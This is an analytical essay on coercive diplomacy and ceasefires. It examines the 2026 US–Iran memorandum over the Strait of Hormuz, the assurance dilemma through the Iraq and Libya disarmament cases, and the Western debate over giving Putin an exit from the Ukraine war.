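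The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June (Xinhua gives the 18th). A US official read its fourteen paragraphs to reporters, and Axios published them in *READ* (2026). The United States agreed to lift the blockade, let Iran sell oil, release Iran's frozen funds and help plan at least $300 billion of reconstruction. Iran repeated that it would not develop nuclear weapons and agreed to keep its nuclear programme unchanged for now. They gave themselves 60 days to agree on enrichment, the stockpile and a schedule for ending sanctions. Chatham House's *Will the US–Iran ceasefire hold?* (2026) called the outcome an "unequal draw" because the United States had done far more damage but had not achieved the political submission it wanted.

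### What Iran promised about the strait

In paragraph 5, Iran said it would "make arrangements using its best efforts" for the safe passage of commercial vessels, free of charge "for 60 days only". Traffic was to start at once and return within 30 days, after Iran had cleared mines and other obstacles. Iran would discuss the "future administration" of the strait with Oman, on the other side, in line with both international law and the sovereign rights of coastal states.

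Each of these phrases supports two readings. Iran promised only its best efforts, so a blocked ship does not prove that it broke its word. Washington could treat the 60 free days as the start of normal traffic, but the wording arguably lets Iran charge a toll afterwards, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI also explains that international law forbids Iran and Oman to hamper peaceful passage through the strait at any time. A government can therefore cite the reference to international law to say that nothing has changed, or the wording on sovereign rights and future administration to say that Iran now runs the waterway.

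The two governments read the clause on the Strait of Hormuz differently. A senior US official said that the agreement "allows us to open the Strait of Hormuz immediately", according to The Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani newspaper. *Fighting While Talking* (Curlee and Tabatabai, 2026) reports that Tehran claimed the same clause as recognition of its control. The Iran scholar Karim Sadjadpour said that the Trump administration had promised a return to the pre-war situation in the strait, but that he had not heard "a single Iranian official say that" (Maloney, Miller and Sadjadpour, 2026, *Iran Wanted to Survive the War. Now What?*).

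The drafters may not have planned all of this. Curlee and Tabatabai suggest that the clause could have been careless work by American negotiators who knew little about Iran or shipping law, though they add that it also hid the main disagreement. An unnamed US official told critics not to "read too much into the language", because the understandings between the two sides mattered more than the document. Khrushchev had also relied on an unwritten understanding, but he knew which missiles would leave which country and in how many months. The memorandum put the promise about the strait in writing, but nobody could tell from it what Iran had to do.

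### How the agreement broke down

Under paragraph 13, talks on the final deal would start only once the parties had begun to carry out the terms on the ceasefire, the blockade, shipping, oil sales and frozen funds. The parties therefore had to act on the disputed clause before holding the talks that might have clarified it. On 1 July, with two of the roughly eight weeks gone, Iran's deputy foreign minister said negotiations on the final agreement had not begun, according to Xinhua's *Senior Iranian, Qatari diplomats discuss implementation of U.S.-Iran peace MoU in Doha* (2026).

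By then the two sides had already exchanged fire. Curlee and Tabatabai report that Iran struck a ship in the strait a week after the signing and the United States replied with what it called "contained" strikes. The two sides agreed to stop, and shipping recovered to 49 crossings on 7 July, the most since the war began. Then Iran hit three more tankers. Washington withdrew Iran's licence to sell oil and bombed about 90 targets along the Iranian coast in one night, and Iran attacked American bases in Kuwait, Bahrain and Jordan. On 8 July Trump declared the ceasefire "over".

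These strikes were limited, like the one on Al Udeid, but neither side was using them to end the fighting. Curlee and Tabatabai read them as a form of bargaining, in which each side used strikes to show the other what harm to expect. A government may launch a limited strike because it wants to stop fighting or because it wants better terms, and its enemy may not be able to tell which. Iran's advance notice of the Al Udeid strike in 2025 had helped show that it wanted to stop.

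Iran said late on 11 July that it had closed the strait, and the United States resumed the blockade three days later (MarineLink's *Hormuz Crossings Decline as US Renews Iran Blockade* (2026)). Only three commodity vessels crossed on 16 July, according to MarineLink's *US-Iran Attacks Escalation Chokes Hormuz Shipping* (2026).

In early August Trump called off a larger assault he had threatened, and Iran and Oman agreed on a two-lane scheme in which ships would enter through Iranian waters and leave through Omani waters. Iran still refused to open the strait until the blockade ended, and Trump vowed never to accept tolls. By mid-August crossings were averaging 12 a day, and Iran was attacking ships it accused of passing without its permission (MarineLink's *Hormuz Traffic Dwindles As US Threatens Economic Pressure* (2026)). The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal. A week later gCaptain's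 *Commodity Vessel Transits Through Strait of Hormuz Hit Three-Month Low, Data Shows* (2026) reported two tankers crossing in a day.

| Date | State of the dispute | Ships crossing in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Strait open | About 110 to 140 |
| Late April | Ceasefire, but strait restricted and ports blockaded | 7 |
| 7 July | Memorandum in force | 49 |
| 16 July | Strikes and blockade resumed | 3 |
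| First half of August | Talks stalled | 12 on average |
| 24 August | Deadline passed | 2 |
| Early December | Talks stalled, blockade in force | 5 or 6 |

The counts come from different trackers, some of which include only certain kinds of ship, so small differences between rows mean little. They also miss ships that switch off their transponders. By August the US Navy was escorting Gulf producers' tankers through the strait at night with their transponders off, according to FleetLeaks' *Middle Eastern Oil Producers Outmaneuver Iran* (2026), so the later figures understate how much oil was getting out. The December figure comes from an Iranian naval commander, who had reason to make the closure sound complete, but an independent measure is close to it. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reports that visible crossings had fallen to 6%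 of a pre-war average of 138 a day, or about eight.

During the autumn Iran shortened the timetable in its offer but changed little of the substance. In September it proposed to reopen the strait after a seven-day halt in hostilities, in return for an end to the blockade, relief from oil sanctions and the release of frozen assets. Trump rejected the proposal (Edwards, *Why Trump rejected Iran’s Hormuz deal but kept the negotiating channel open*, 2026). By 2 November Iran had cut the seven days to two, which an Iranian spokesman presented as a sign of good faith (Euronews, *Iran says it can reopen Hormuz in two days*, 2026). On 17 November American aircraft bombed a missile site on the Iranian island of Qeshm, and Iran again attacked targets in Kuwait and Bahrain.

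On 4 December a senior Iranian figure, Mohsen Rezaei, accused Trump of refusing to admit defeat and said the strait would stay closed until the United States met Iran's seven demands (Israel National News' *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands* (2026)). The next day Araghchi was more conciliatory. He said the June memorandum was still an "available basis" for talks, Xinhua reported. The American blockade remained in force.

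### Was the pause worth having?

While the truce still held, *A grand bargain is in sight*, an article in Responsible Statecraft, argued that the memorandum had "bought vital time" and asked negotiators to use it to build a golden bridge. The April ceasefire had already stopped most of the fighting, so the memorandum's added benefits were mainly economic. Iran had 26 days without a blockade, from 18 June to 14 July. Trump had said in April that the blockade was costing Iran $500 million a day. At that rate the 26 days would be worth $13 billion, though he had reason to exaggerate. Other countries regained some of their shipping, but at best well under half of normal traffic.

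The value of the pause also depends on how each side used it. Chatham House observed in June that both governments were buying time. Iran wanted to assess the damage to its military and nuclear sites and restore its oil income, and Trump wanted lower oil prices before the elections. Commercial satellite images later showed Iran rebuilding damaged nuclear and missile sites, which made the pause less valuable to Washington.

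Defenders of the vague wording can argue that no precise agreement was on offer. In April Iran's leaders could not agree among themselves about enrichment, and demanding exact terms might have produced no text at all. Sadjadpour, who doubted that much would follow from the memorandum, counted only two or three major compromises by the Islamic Republic. It usually made them when it was under heavy pressure and had "a limited, face-saving diplomatic outcome" available.

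Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, uses earlier nuclear deals with Iran to argue against ambiguity. In 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend "all uranium enrichment". Iran thought it could still make centrifuge parts and the gas that centrifuges enrich, the Europeans thought it could not, and the deal collapsed in less than a year. In 2004 Iran agreed to negotiate "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans thought this required Iran to give up enrichment permanently. Iran disagreed, and that deal failed the following year. The 2015 agreement allowed some enrichment but set out the limits, inspections and benefits in 159 pages. American intelligence judged in 2018 that Iran was complying.

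Acton compares only three agreements, and the detailed one also ended, when Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Exact wording makes cheating easier to see, but it cannot stop a government from withdrawing. Acton's case is stronger on how the vague deals failed, because in both the parties disagreed about terms they had left undefined. In 2026 he expected the same problem with Iran's promise to keep the "status quo" of its nuclear programme, since neither side had said whether Iran could dig out buried uranium. The agreement broke down over shipping before anyone had properly tested that clause.

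Curlee and Tabatabai write that studies of other ceasefires associate putting off the key questions with collapse. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), a study of ceasefires after wars between states since 1946, the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, which had provisions such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions to handle disputes. But governments that deeply distrust each other may be both less able to agree on details and more likely to fight again, in which case the missing details are partly a symptom of that distrust. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen found in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) that ceasefires tend to fail when outsiders press the two sides to stop before the fighting has shown what each can expect to win. This fits Curlee and Tabatabai's view that mediators halted the war in 2026 before either government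 had accepted that it could gain nothing more by force.

Korea shows that a truce can last even when it leaves the largest question open. The 1953 armistice recommended a political conference within three months. The conference met late, in 1954, and failed, and the two Koreas have never signed a peace treaty. Yet the armistice has held for more than seventy years, helped by American troops in the South and by exact terms on where each army had to stand. Its negotiators put off Korea's political future but were clear about what soldiers should do in the meantime. The negotiators of June 2026 put off the nuclear question, probably unavoidably, but also left unclear whether a tanker needed Iran's permission to pass.

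That second gap probably helped to restart the fighting. Iran said it was attacking ships that crossed without permission. Tehran considered this enforcement of a right that the United States had accepted, while Washington considered it a breach of the truce. Clearer wording might not have saved the agreement, though. Israel and Hezbollah kept fighting, and Iran at one point suspended the talks on the strait because of Israeli strikes in Lebanon. Iran also distrusted American promises, and it could put pressure on Washington by attacking ships however the agreement was worded.

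In November mediators were again discussing a deal to reopen the strait in return for some sanctions relief and leave the nuclear programme for later (Kim 2026, a Korean-language iNews24 report citing the Associated Press). They could make it more durable than the June memorandum by stating who may stop a ship, on what grounds, and whether anyone may charge for passage. But Trump has sworn never to accept tolls and Iran wants others to recognise its control, so clear terms would force at least one of them to publicly give up its claim, whereas in June both could keep theirs.

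## Why the target must believe it will be spared

A government that expects an attack whether or not it gives way has little reason to give way. By refusing, it at least keeps what the coercer wanted it to surrender. A coercer therefore has to convince the target both that refusing will bring an attack and that complying will prevent one.

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that the steps that make a threat more believable make the promise of restraint less believable, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. Troops on a border show that the coercer is ready to invade, but they will still be there after the target complies. Allies who join a sanctions campaign make the sanctions hurt more, but any ally may have its own reasons to keep the sanctions in place.

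Unlike a reward, an assurance gives the target nothing new. American governments give assurances much less attention than threats. Pauly counted both in US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

Some invented numbers show how a stronger threat can backfire. Suppose a government counts giving way as a loss of 45 and being attacked as a loss of 100. It puts the chance of an attack at 60% if it refuses and 10% if it complies. Its expected loss is 60 if it refuses and 45 + 10 = 55 if it complies, so it complies. Then the coercer moves more bombers into range, and the government raises its estimates to 90% and 50%. Its expected loss is now 90 if it refuses and 45 + 50 = 95 if it complies, so it refuses, although it finds the threat more believable than before.

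Complying is the better choice only if

c < (q − r)P

where *c* is the cost of the concession, *P* is the damage from an attack, *q* is the chance of an attack after a refusal and *r* is the chance after compliance. The coercer needs a wide gap between *q* and *r*, and a high *q* is not enough.

A more destructive threat can make up for an unconvincing promise. If the extra bombers raised the damage from 100 to 120, the government would comply, because 40% of 120 is 48. Pauly accepts that something like this happened in 2003, when Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons after the United States invaded Iraq, although nobody had offered it any assurance. Iran continued some of the research in secret.

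### Does power weaken a promise?

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested the dilemma on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an invented crisis, set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands and threatened to pressure American forces in the East China Sea if the United States refused.

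The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept to a 2020 deal with Vietnam over some other islands or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents took the role of a policy adviser and judged how likely China was to act against American forces if the United States refused the demand, and if it accepted. They then chose one of four responses, ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it whatever the consequences.

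| Detail in the story | Belief in China's threat (5-point scale) | Trust in China's restraint (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger power | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier deal | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Greater power made China's threat more believable and its promise less so, as the dilemma predicts. But the effect on the threat was about twice as large, and respondents were on balance less willing to resist a stronger China. A record of restraint raised trust without weakening the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

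Cebul and colleagues suggest that the United States struggles to coerce others because of its strength. Their experiment shows that strength has a drawback, but not that the drawback outweighs the advantage. It might where the target is already sure of the threat, because extra power would then add little to *q* but could still raise *r*. But the respondents had been unsure whether China would act. They were also ordinary citizens deciding about islands that Japan controls, which is very different from a dictator deciding whether to give up a weapons programme.

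In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) offers another reason why strong states' threats often fail. A government that yields to a powerful neighbour shows that it can be pushed around, and the neighbour may come back for more. The government may therefore fight a war it expects to lose in order to discourage later demands. The coercer could offset the damage to the target's reputation by compensating the target or demanding less, but Sechser argues that military strength worsens the information problems that make this difficult. In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) studied more than 200 threats and found that states gave in more readily when they did not expect another challenge.

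Cebul and colleagues think the target's reasoning can be simpler. If the coercer will make intolerable demands whether or not the target yields, yielding gains nothing, and the target may refuse even if it has no hope of building a reputation. The two explanations point to different remedies, because a payment can compensate a government for looking weak but does not stop a coercer that has already decided to return.

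### Why a coercer might punish a target that complies

Some coercers are insincere, as Japan was in 1941 when it kept diplomats negotiating in Washington after it had decided on war. Others want to make an example of someone. In 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, and Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, pressed for air strikes even after the crew's release because he did not want other governments to think they could take hostages and go unpunished.

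Pauly gives three reasons why a coercer that intends to keep its promise may still fail to do so. One is that it may use the same punishment to enforce several demands. South Africa's leaders, for example, refused for years to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they expected the sanctions to continue as long as apartheid did. A coercer can address this by attaching a separate penalty to each demand, so that meeting one brings some relief.

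The coercer may also be unable to control its allies or its own legislature. In 1757 a French general let the British garrison of Fort William Henry, in New York, surrender and march away. His Native American allies, who had come to fight in return for plunder, attacked the retreating column. To reassure a target, a coercer has to restrain those who could undermine a deal, buy them off or keep them out of the talks.

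The third danger comes from what the target reveals when it complies. A government that admits to a secret weapons programme may look more dangerous than the coercer had thought, and so invite the attack it was trying to avoid. The coercer can reduce the target's fear of this by showing how much the coercer already knows.

Pauly looked for these problems in attempts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Of the 21 attempts he counted that used threats of sanctions or force, 15 won some concession. That is about twice the usual success rate for coercion, but he included partial and temporary concessions. The total also cannot show whether assurances made the difference, so he relied on detailed histories of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran to examine that question.

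### Iraq gives up its weapons and keeps the sanctions

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Sanctions were to end once inspectors had confirmed it had done so. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had the weapons secretly destroyed that year, along with many of the records. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, told the official preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration to mention only what was already known abroad.

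Saddam recorded his meetings, and the tapes American forces captured in 2003 give unusually direct evidence of what he expected. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return.

In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors. Iraqi officials, guessing what he would reveal, packed the remaining documents into a henhouse on his farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. In a review after the 2003 invasion, the CIA judged that Iraq had genuinely been trying to come clean while saving face. But at the time, the inspectors learned that Iraq had done much more than they had suspected to turn germs into weapons, and Western governments concluded that it was very good at hiding things.

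American officials also made the promise of relief harder to believe. In March 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He stopped cooperating in August 1998. Congress passed a law that October making his removal American policy, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December.

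Pauly considers the assurance dilemma the best explanation for Saddam's behaviour from 1993 to 1998. After that, Washington was demanding the end of his rule, which no promise could make acceptable to him. The dilemma also does not explain why he readmitted inspectors in late 2002, when an American invasion was looming. By then he had almost nothing left to give up. In March 2003 President George W. Bush publicly gave him 48 hours to leave the country, but had already said in private that American troops would go in even if he left.

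The tapes do not make the American position unreasonable, because Saddam had lied about his weapons for years and had destroyed the evidence that could have cleared him. His concealment made Washington less willing to lift the sanctions, and the sanctions made him less willing to disclose more.

### How Libya came to trust the promise

In the 1980s the United States wanted to remove Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, and bombed one of his homes. It dropped that aim only in the late 1990s. The two main disputes by then were over Libya's weapons programmes and the 1988 bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. In August 1998 the United States and Britain began treating the two disputes separately. UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial, while American sanctions would remain until it gave up its weapons. Libya handed over the men the following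 April, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

Fear alone did not persuade Gaddafi to give up the weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 he offered to help the United States against terrorism, but he also paid A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who sold nuclear technology on the black market, between $100 million and $200 million for a plant to enrich uranium.

In early 2003 Gaddafi's son Seif approached British intelligence, and secret talks began in March, just before the invasion of Iraq. Gaddafi suspected a trap. He told his foreign minister that if he admitted to having weapons, the Americans and British would use the admission against him as they had against Saddam.

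Bush assigned the talks with Libya to the CIA and kept them secret from officials who might have wrecked them, including John Bolton, the State Department's hard-line arms control chief. Israel didn't know about them either. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walked into the breakfast room of a Geneva hotel while the negotiators were waiting there for the Libyans, and a British officer hurried to send the Libyans to another floor.

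In October, American and British intelligence officers intercepted a ship, the *BBC China*, and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Bolton wanted to announce the seizure at a press conference. Instead, the negotiators showed the evidence privately to Libya's intelligence chief, and Libya let in a team of experts less than two weeks later. Libya still concealed much of the nuclear programme. In November the CIA produced a recording of a Libyan official discussing the purchase with Khan, and in December the Libyans handed over their designs for a nuclear warhead.

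Then American soldiers captured Saddam, and Gaddafi hesitated again. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, called him and promised that Britain and the United States would respond well if he was open about the weapons. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give them up.

Bush's officials credited the invasion of Iraq. It probably made Gaddafi more willing to bargain, but he went on importing nuclear equipment for months afterwards, and the capture of Saddam made him pause when the deal was nearly done. That sequence supports Pauly's argument. The seizure of the *BBC China* is weaker evidence, because it deprived Libya of equipment and exposed its supplier, adding to the pressure as well as the reassurance. Seif later said that the two governments' discreet handling of the seizure had convinced his father of their good faith. Few Libyan records are available to check his account,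 and most of the other witnesses are American or British.

### The intervention of 2011

Libya benefited from the agreement at first. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and in 2006 restored full diplomatic relations. That June, Britain and Libya signed a letter in which each promised not to use or threaten force against the other. In 2011 Gaddafi tried to crush a rebellion, and American, British and other NATO aircraft attacked his forces. The rebels overthrew and killed him.

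Pauly counts the intervention as a broken assurance. He also found that the 2003 bargain hardly came up when President Barack Obama and his advisers debated what to do. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that countries such as Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons, and the discussion moved on.

The governments that intervened could answer that their promise to spare Gaddafi covered his weapons programmes, not a massacre of his opponents. The UN Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians. This is a serious defence, but it does little to reassure another government deciding whether to disarm, because that government cannot know which later dispute will lead the coercer to act against it again.

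North Korea has drawn that conclusion publicly. After Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, recommended the "Libya model" in 2018, a North Korean vice foreign minister said that her country had made great sacrifices to become strong so that it would not follow Libya. A broken promise makes later ones harder to believe, but states may still accept them. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, less than four years after Gaddafi's death.

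### Ways to make the promise binding

The two sides can divide the bargain into small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. If a weapons programme is worth 100 to the target, handing it over in ten equal parts exposes only 10 at a time, and both sides have a reason to keep going while later steps remain. Libya's disarmament went roughly like this, with visits by experts, then the removal of equipment, then an end to sanctions. But by 2011 Libya had no weapons programme left to trade, and Gaddafi still needed the promise of restraint to hold for as long as he ruled. This approach also works badly when one step carries most of the value, as surrendering the last few warheads would.

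An outside guarantor can hold the payment or undertake to act if the coercer breaks its word. In August 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of Iran's oil revenue, frozen in South Korea, in exchange for five American prisoners. Qatar was to hold the money and supervise its use. Iran freed the prisoners in September. In October Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to block the money before Iran had received any of it. Qatar hosts the American air base at Al Udeid, so it was badly placed to refuse. Libya had no independent guarantor, since Britain, which had vouched for American intentions in 2003, joined the attack in 2011. A useful guarantor has to be able and willing to oppose the coercer years later, and guarantees for Ukraine face the same difficulty.

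The coercer can pay before the target complies. In the example above, the government refused because it expected to lose 95 by complying and 90 by refusing. An advance payment worth more than 5 would change its mind, even if it still saw a 50% chance of attack. Pauly objects that payments do not address the target's suspicion, but a payment that makes the target harder to attack can ease it, because a coercer planning an attack would not want to make that payment. Coercers usually insist that the target comply first, because it may take the money and keep its weapons. When Libya asked for a non-aggression pact early in the talks of 2003, the United States and Britain replied that it had to disarm first. Even if they had paid Libya in advance, the money would not have saved Gaddafi unless he had spent it on air defences.

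A coercer can also limit its own ability to resume coercion by withdrawing troops or by imposing sanctions that expire unless it votes to renew them. Such limits fit Sechser's finding that states yield more readily when they do not expect another challenge. But these limits are hard to make permanent. Before the 2015 agreement with Iran, the Obama administration secured a law that restricted how far Congress could obstruct sanctions relief, but the law did not restrict the next president, and Trump reimposed the sanctions in 2018. Withdrawing ground troops also would not have protected Libya, which was attacked from the air.

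The target is safer if it can hurt a coercer that cheats. Khrushchev could accept Kennedy's unwritten promise to remove the Jupiter missiles partly because revealing it would have damaged Kennedy. Gaddafi gave up a nuclear programme that might one day have let him punish a broken promise, although it had not produced a bomb and perhaps never would have. A coercer that wants disarmament can seldom let the target keep enough to defend itself. Iran kept some of its centrifuges under the 2015 agreement, so it could expand enrichment after Trump withdrew, but the prospect of this had not deterred him.

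## Did Russia need an exit from Ukraine?

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, failed to take Kyiv, and left the north of the country about five weeks later. By the autumn it was losing ground in the east and south too. The American and European governments arming Ukraine began to argue about whether President Vladimir Putin needed a way to stop. He had nuclear weapons, so a Russian defeat could be dangerous for everyone. Kennedy had American missiles to trade in 1962, but the West could offer Putin little of its own beyond sanctions relief and promises, because the land he wanted belonged to Ukraine.

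### The case for a way out

President Emmanuel Macron of France gave the argument its best-known slogan in an interview published in June 2022, when he said that the West must not humiliate Russia, so that diplomats could build a way out once the fighting stopped. A month earlier, in Strasbourg, he had recalled the terms that the victors of the First World War dictated to Germany in 1919 and the Second World War that followed.

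Sandford (2022), in *What has Macron said about the need not to 'humiliate Russia'?*, reports that Macron had spent about a hundred hours talking to Putin since December and said he had told him that the invasion was a historic mistake. Macron supported sending arms to Ukraine and said that Ukraine and Russia would decide how any negotiation ended. He was mostly asking for restraint after the war. Mujtaba Rahman, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, complained that critics thought Macron wanted to give Putin a "going-home present", which he had never proposed. But critics had to guess what Macron meant, because he kept saying that Russia must not be humiliated without explaining what that would require.

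At a Democratic fundraiser in New York on 6 October 2022, President Joe Biden said his administration was trying to work out, "What is Putin's off-ramp?" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden at Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee Reception*, 2022). Biden had no exit to propose, but he wondered how Putin could get out without losing face and "significant power within Russia". Goemans studied the second concern, that of leaders who fear what will happen to them after a defeat. Biden also thought Putin was serious about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons because the Russian army was doing so badly.

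Samuel Charap, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made a case that depended much less on Putin's feelings. In October 2022, RAND's *Planning Now for a Negotiated Outcome in Ukraine* argued that Biden had done little to prepare for the negotiation that he said would end the war. A longer report by Charap and Priebe, *Avoiding a Long War*, argued that the United States had more to gain from a shorter war than from helping Ukraine recover more territory. They suggested that Washington could make talks more attractive by promising Ukraine long-term security and telling Russia how it could get sanctions lifted.

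Charap (2023) argued in *An Unwinnable War* that neither army could defeat the other decisively, even with outside help, and that the war might continue even if Ukraine recovered all its territory, because Russia could keep firing missiles from its own side of the border. He thought the realistic outcome was an armistice that stopped the fighting while both governments kept their claims. The National Interest's *Washington Has No Interest in Pursuing Peace in Ukraine* lists his three models as the Korean armistice, American security arrangements with Israel, and the group of outside powers that coordinated diplomacy over Bosnia. The Korean negotiations had taken two years, so Charap wanted talks to start while the armies were still fighting.

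By November 2024 the argument had moved towards the centre of American foreign policy. In *The Perfect Has Become the Enemy of the Good in Ukraine*, Richard Haass, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, urged Washington to give up the aim of recovering all of Ukraine's land by force and to seek a ceasefire that left the country independent and able to defend itself (Haass, 2024).

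### The case against

The journalist and historian Anne Applebaum answered the first version of this argument in *The Atlantic* in May 2022. She wrote that people who wanted to build Putin an off-ramp assumed he was looking for one, but nothing he said or did suggested he wanted to stop. They also assumed he would keep an agreement, when he might use a ceasefire to rearm and attack again. She concluded that Europe would be safe only if Russia lost so clearly that Russians came to see the invasion as a mistake, even if that humiliated Putin.

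Timothy Snyder, a historian of eastern Europe, thought that Putin might well want to leave Ukraine but would need no help. Putin controlled Russian television, so whatever happened in Ukraine, he could tell the public that he had won or change the subject. Snyder argued that it therefore made no sense for outsiders to create an exit for him. In an essay the day before Biden's fundraiser, Snyder suggested that the war might end if defeat set Russia's powerful men against one another and Putin brought troops home to protect his own position.

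Applebaum and Snyder agreed about what the West should do but made different predictions about Putin. If Applebaum was right, he would refuse good exits. Snyder expected him to retreat when he had to and explain the retreat away.

In *Why Ukraine Shouldn't Negotiate with Putin*, Robert Person used bargaining theory to reach a similar conclusion. He argued that skilled diplomats might negotiate a settlement if the war were about territory or NATO membership, but that Russia had invaded for deeper reasons, so talk of a negotiated end was wishful thinking. The best test of this claim about Putin's aims is what terms he asked for when his army was doing badly.

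### An exit that someone else pays for

Ukraine objected to a face-saving exit regardless of what Putin was thinking. Its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, replied to Macron that calls to avoid humiliating Russia "can only humiliate France", as Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine says Macron remarks on Russia can only humiliate France* (2022) reported. President Volodymyr Zelensky had told Italian television in May that Ukraine would not give up its territory to save Putin's face. He said Macron had looked in vain for an exit for Russia. Macron's office denied that he had ever asked Ukraine for concessions.

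Later that month Zelensky complained about "great geopoliticians" who wanted to trade land for peace and never thought about the people living on it. Ukrainians already knew what occupation could mean, because Russian troops had killed hundreds of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, before retreating. In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest over the deportation of Ukrainian children from occupied areas. Ceding even a few districts would put their residents under the same Russian authorities.

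Allies can disagree about an exit even if they want the same side to win, because they gain and lose different amounts from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ending the war now is worth 20 to the United States and 40 to Ukraine, but the deal requires Ukraine to give up land it values at 50. The United States gains 20, while Ukraine has a net loss of 10. The United States will think the offer sensible and Ukraine stubborn, although each is judging its own gains and losses correctly.

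The two could still agree if Washington gave Ukraine something worth more than 10, such as a believable promise to defend it, and gave up less than 20 in doing so. But the promise is believable only if the United States would really risk war with Russia, and that risk may outweigh what Washington gains from the deal. If Washington refuses to compensate Ukraine, it is asking Ukraine to bear the whole burden of making peace for both of them.

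Land is only one possible concession to Russia. A promise not to overthrow Putin takes nothing from Ukraine, and sanctions relief takes little unless Russia spends the money on weapons. Much of the public debate failed to distinguish between these concessions, so people who wanted to reassure Putin sounded as if they wanted to give him Donetsk.

### The Istanbul draft of 2022

Russian and Ukrainian negotiators first met in Belarus four days after the invasion. Roman Abramovich, a Russian billionaire who knew Putin, acted as a go-between. In March he took Putin a handwritten note from Zelensky setting out the terms Ukraine would accept, according to a Sunday Times report cited by The Jerusalem Post. Putin reportedly replied that he would thrash the Ukrainians.

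On 29 March the delegations met in Istanbul and agreed on a framework for a treaty. Ukraine would become permanently neutral, with no foreign bases, and would give up joining NATO. In return, a group of guarantor states, including the United States, Britain, China, France and Russia itself, would help defend it if anyone attacked. The two sides would take 10 to 15 years to settle the status of Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014. The deal offered Putin a way to end the war and claim a gain from it, since he had named Ukraine's possible NATO membership as a reason for starting it.

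Charap and the historian Sergey Radchenko obtained drafts of the treaty and interviewed people involved. In their 2024 account, which also appears as New Kontinent's *A Hidden History of Diplomacy That Came Up Short*, they found that the negotiators made substantial progress before the talks broke off in May. The Boston radio station WBUR (2024) introduced an interview with them by saying the two sides "came close to a settlement".

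That seems generous, given the drafts. In mid-April Russia wanted to limit Ukraine's peacetime army to 85,000 troops and 342 tanks, while Ukraine wanted 250,000 troops and 800 tanks. The delegations had left territory for Putin and Zelensky to settle in person. Russia also proposed that the guarantors could act only if all of them agreed. Since Russia would be a guarantor, it could have attacked Ukraine again and vetoed the response.

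The Western guarantors had not agreed to any of this either. Aris (2024), in *Fresh evidence suggests that the April 2022 Istanbul peace deal*, calls the deal stillborn because the negotiators committed Western governments to obligations without consulting them. In return for neutrality, Ukraine was to receive a promise from the United States and others to fight Russia, which they had refused to do in February.

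Other popular explanations for the talks' failure are weaker. Ukrainians discovered the killings in Bucha at the start of April, but Charap and Radchenko found that work on the treaty continued and even sped up afterwards. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, visited Kyiv on 9 April and told Zelensky that Putin would keep whatever he got and prepare his next attack. Putin has since used the visit to blame the West for prolonging the war. Charap and Radchenko reject the claim that Johnson forced Ukraine to stop negotiating, but they think the West's lack of enthusiasm and Ukraine's victory in the battle for Kyiv made Zelensky less interested in talks.

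Skidelsky (2025), a critic of Western policy who is sympathetic to a negotiated peace, writes in *The Lost Peace?* that the two sides were never as close as their wording implied. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, which has good reason to distrust Russia, agrees. Its *Russia's myth of agreements with Ukraine* says the sides were far apart on occupied territory and on Ukraine's future security.

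The episode does weaken the simplest form of Applebaum's claim. For some weeks in 2022, Putin's negotiators discussed terms well short of conquering Ukraine. It is impossible to know whether he would have signed, and the veto he wanted suggests that he was keeping the option of invading again.

### The nuclear alarm of autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region in a few days. Putin responded on 21 September by calling up 300,000 reservists and warning that Russia would use every weapon available to defend its territory. Nine days later he declared four partly occupied Ukrainian regions to be Russian, which extended that warning to land his army was losing. Zelensky then signed a decree ruling out talks with Putin, so each president had now signalled to the other that he could not back down.

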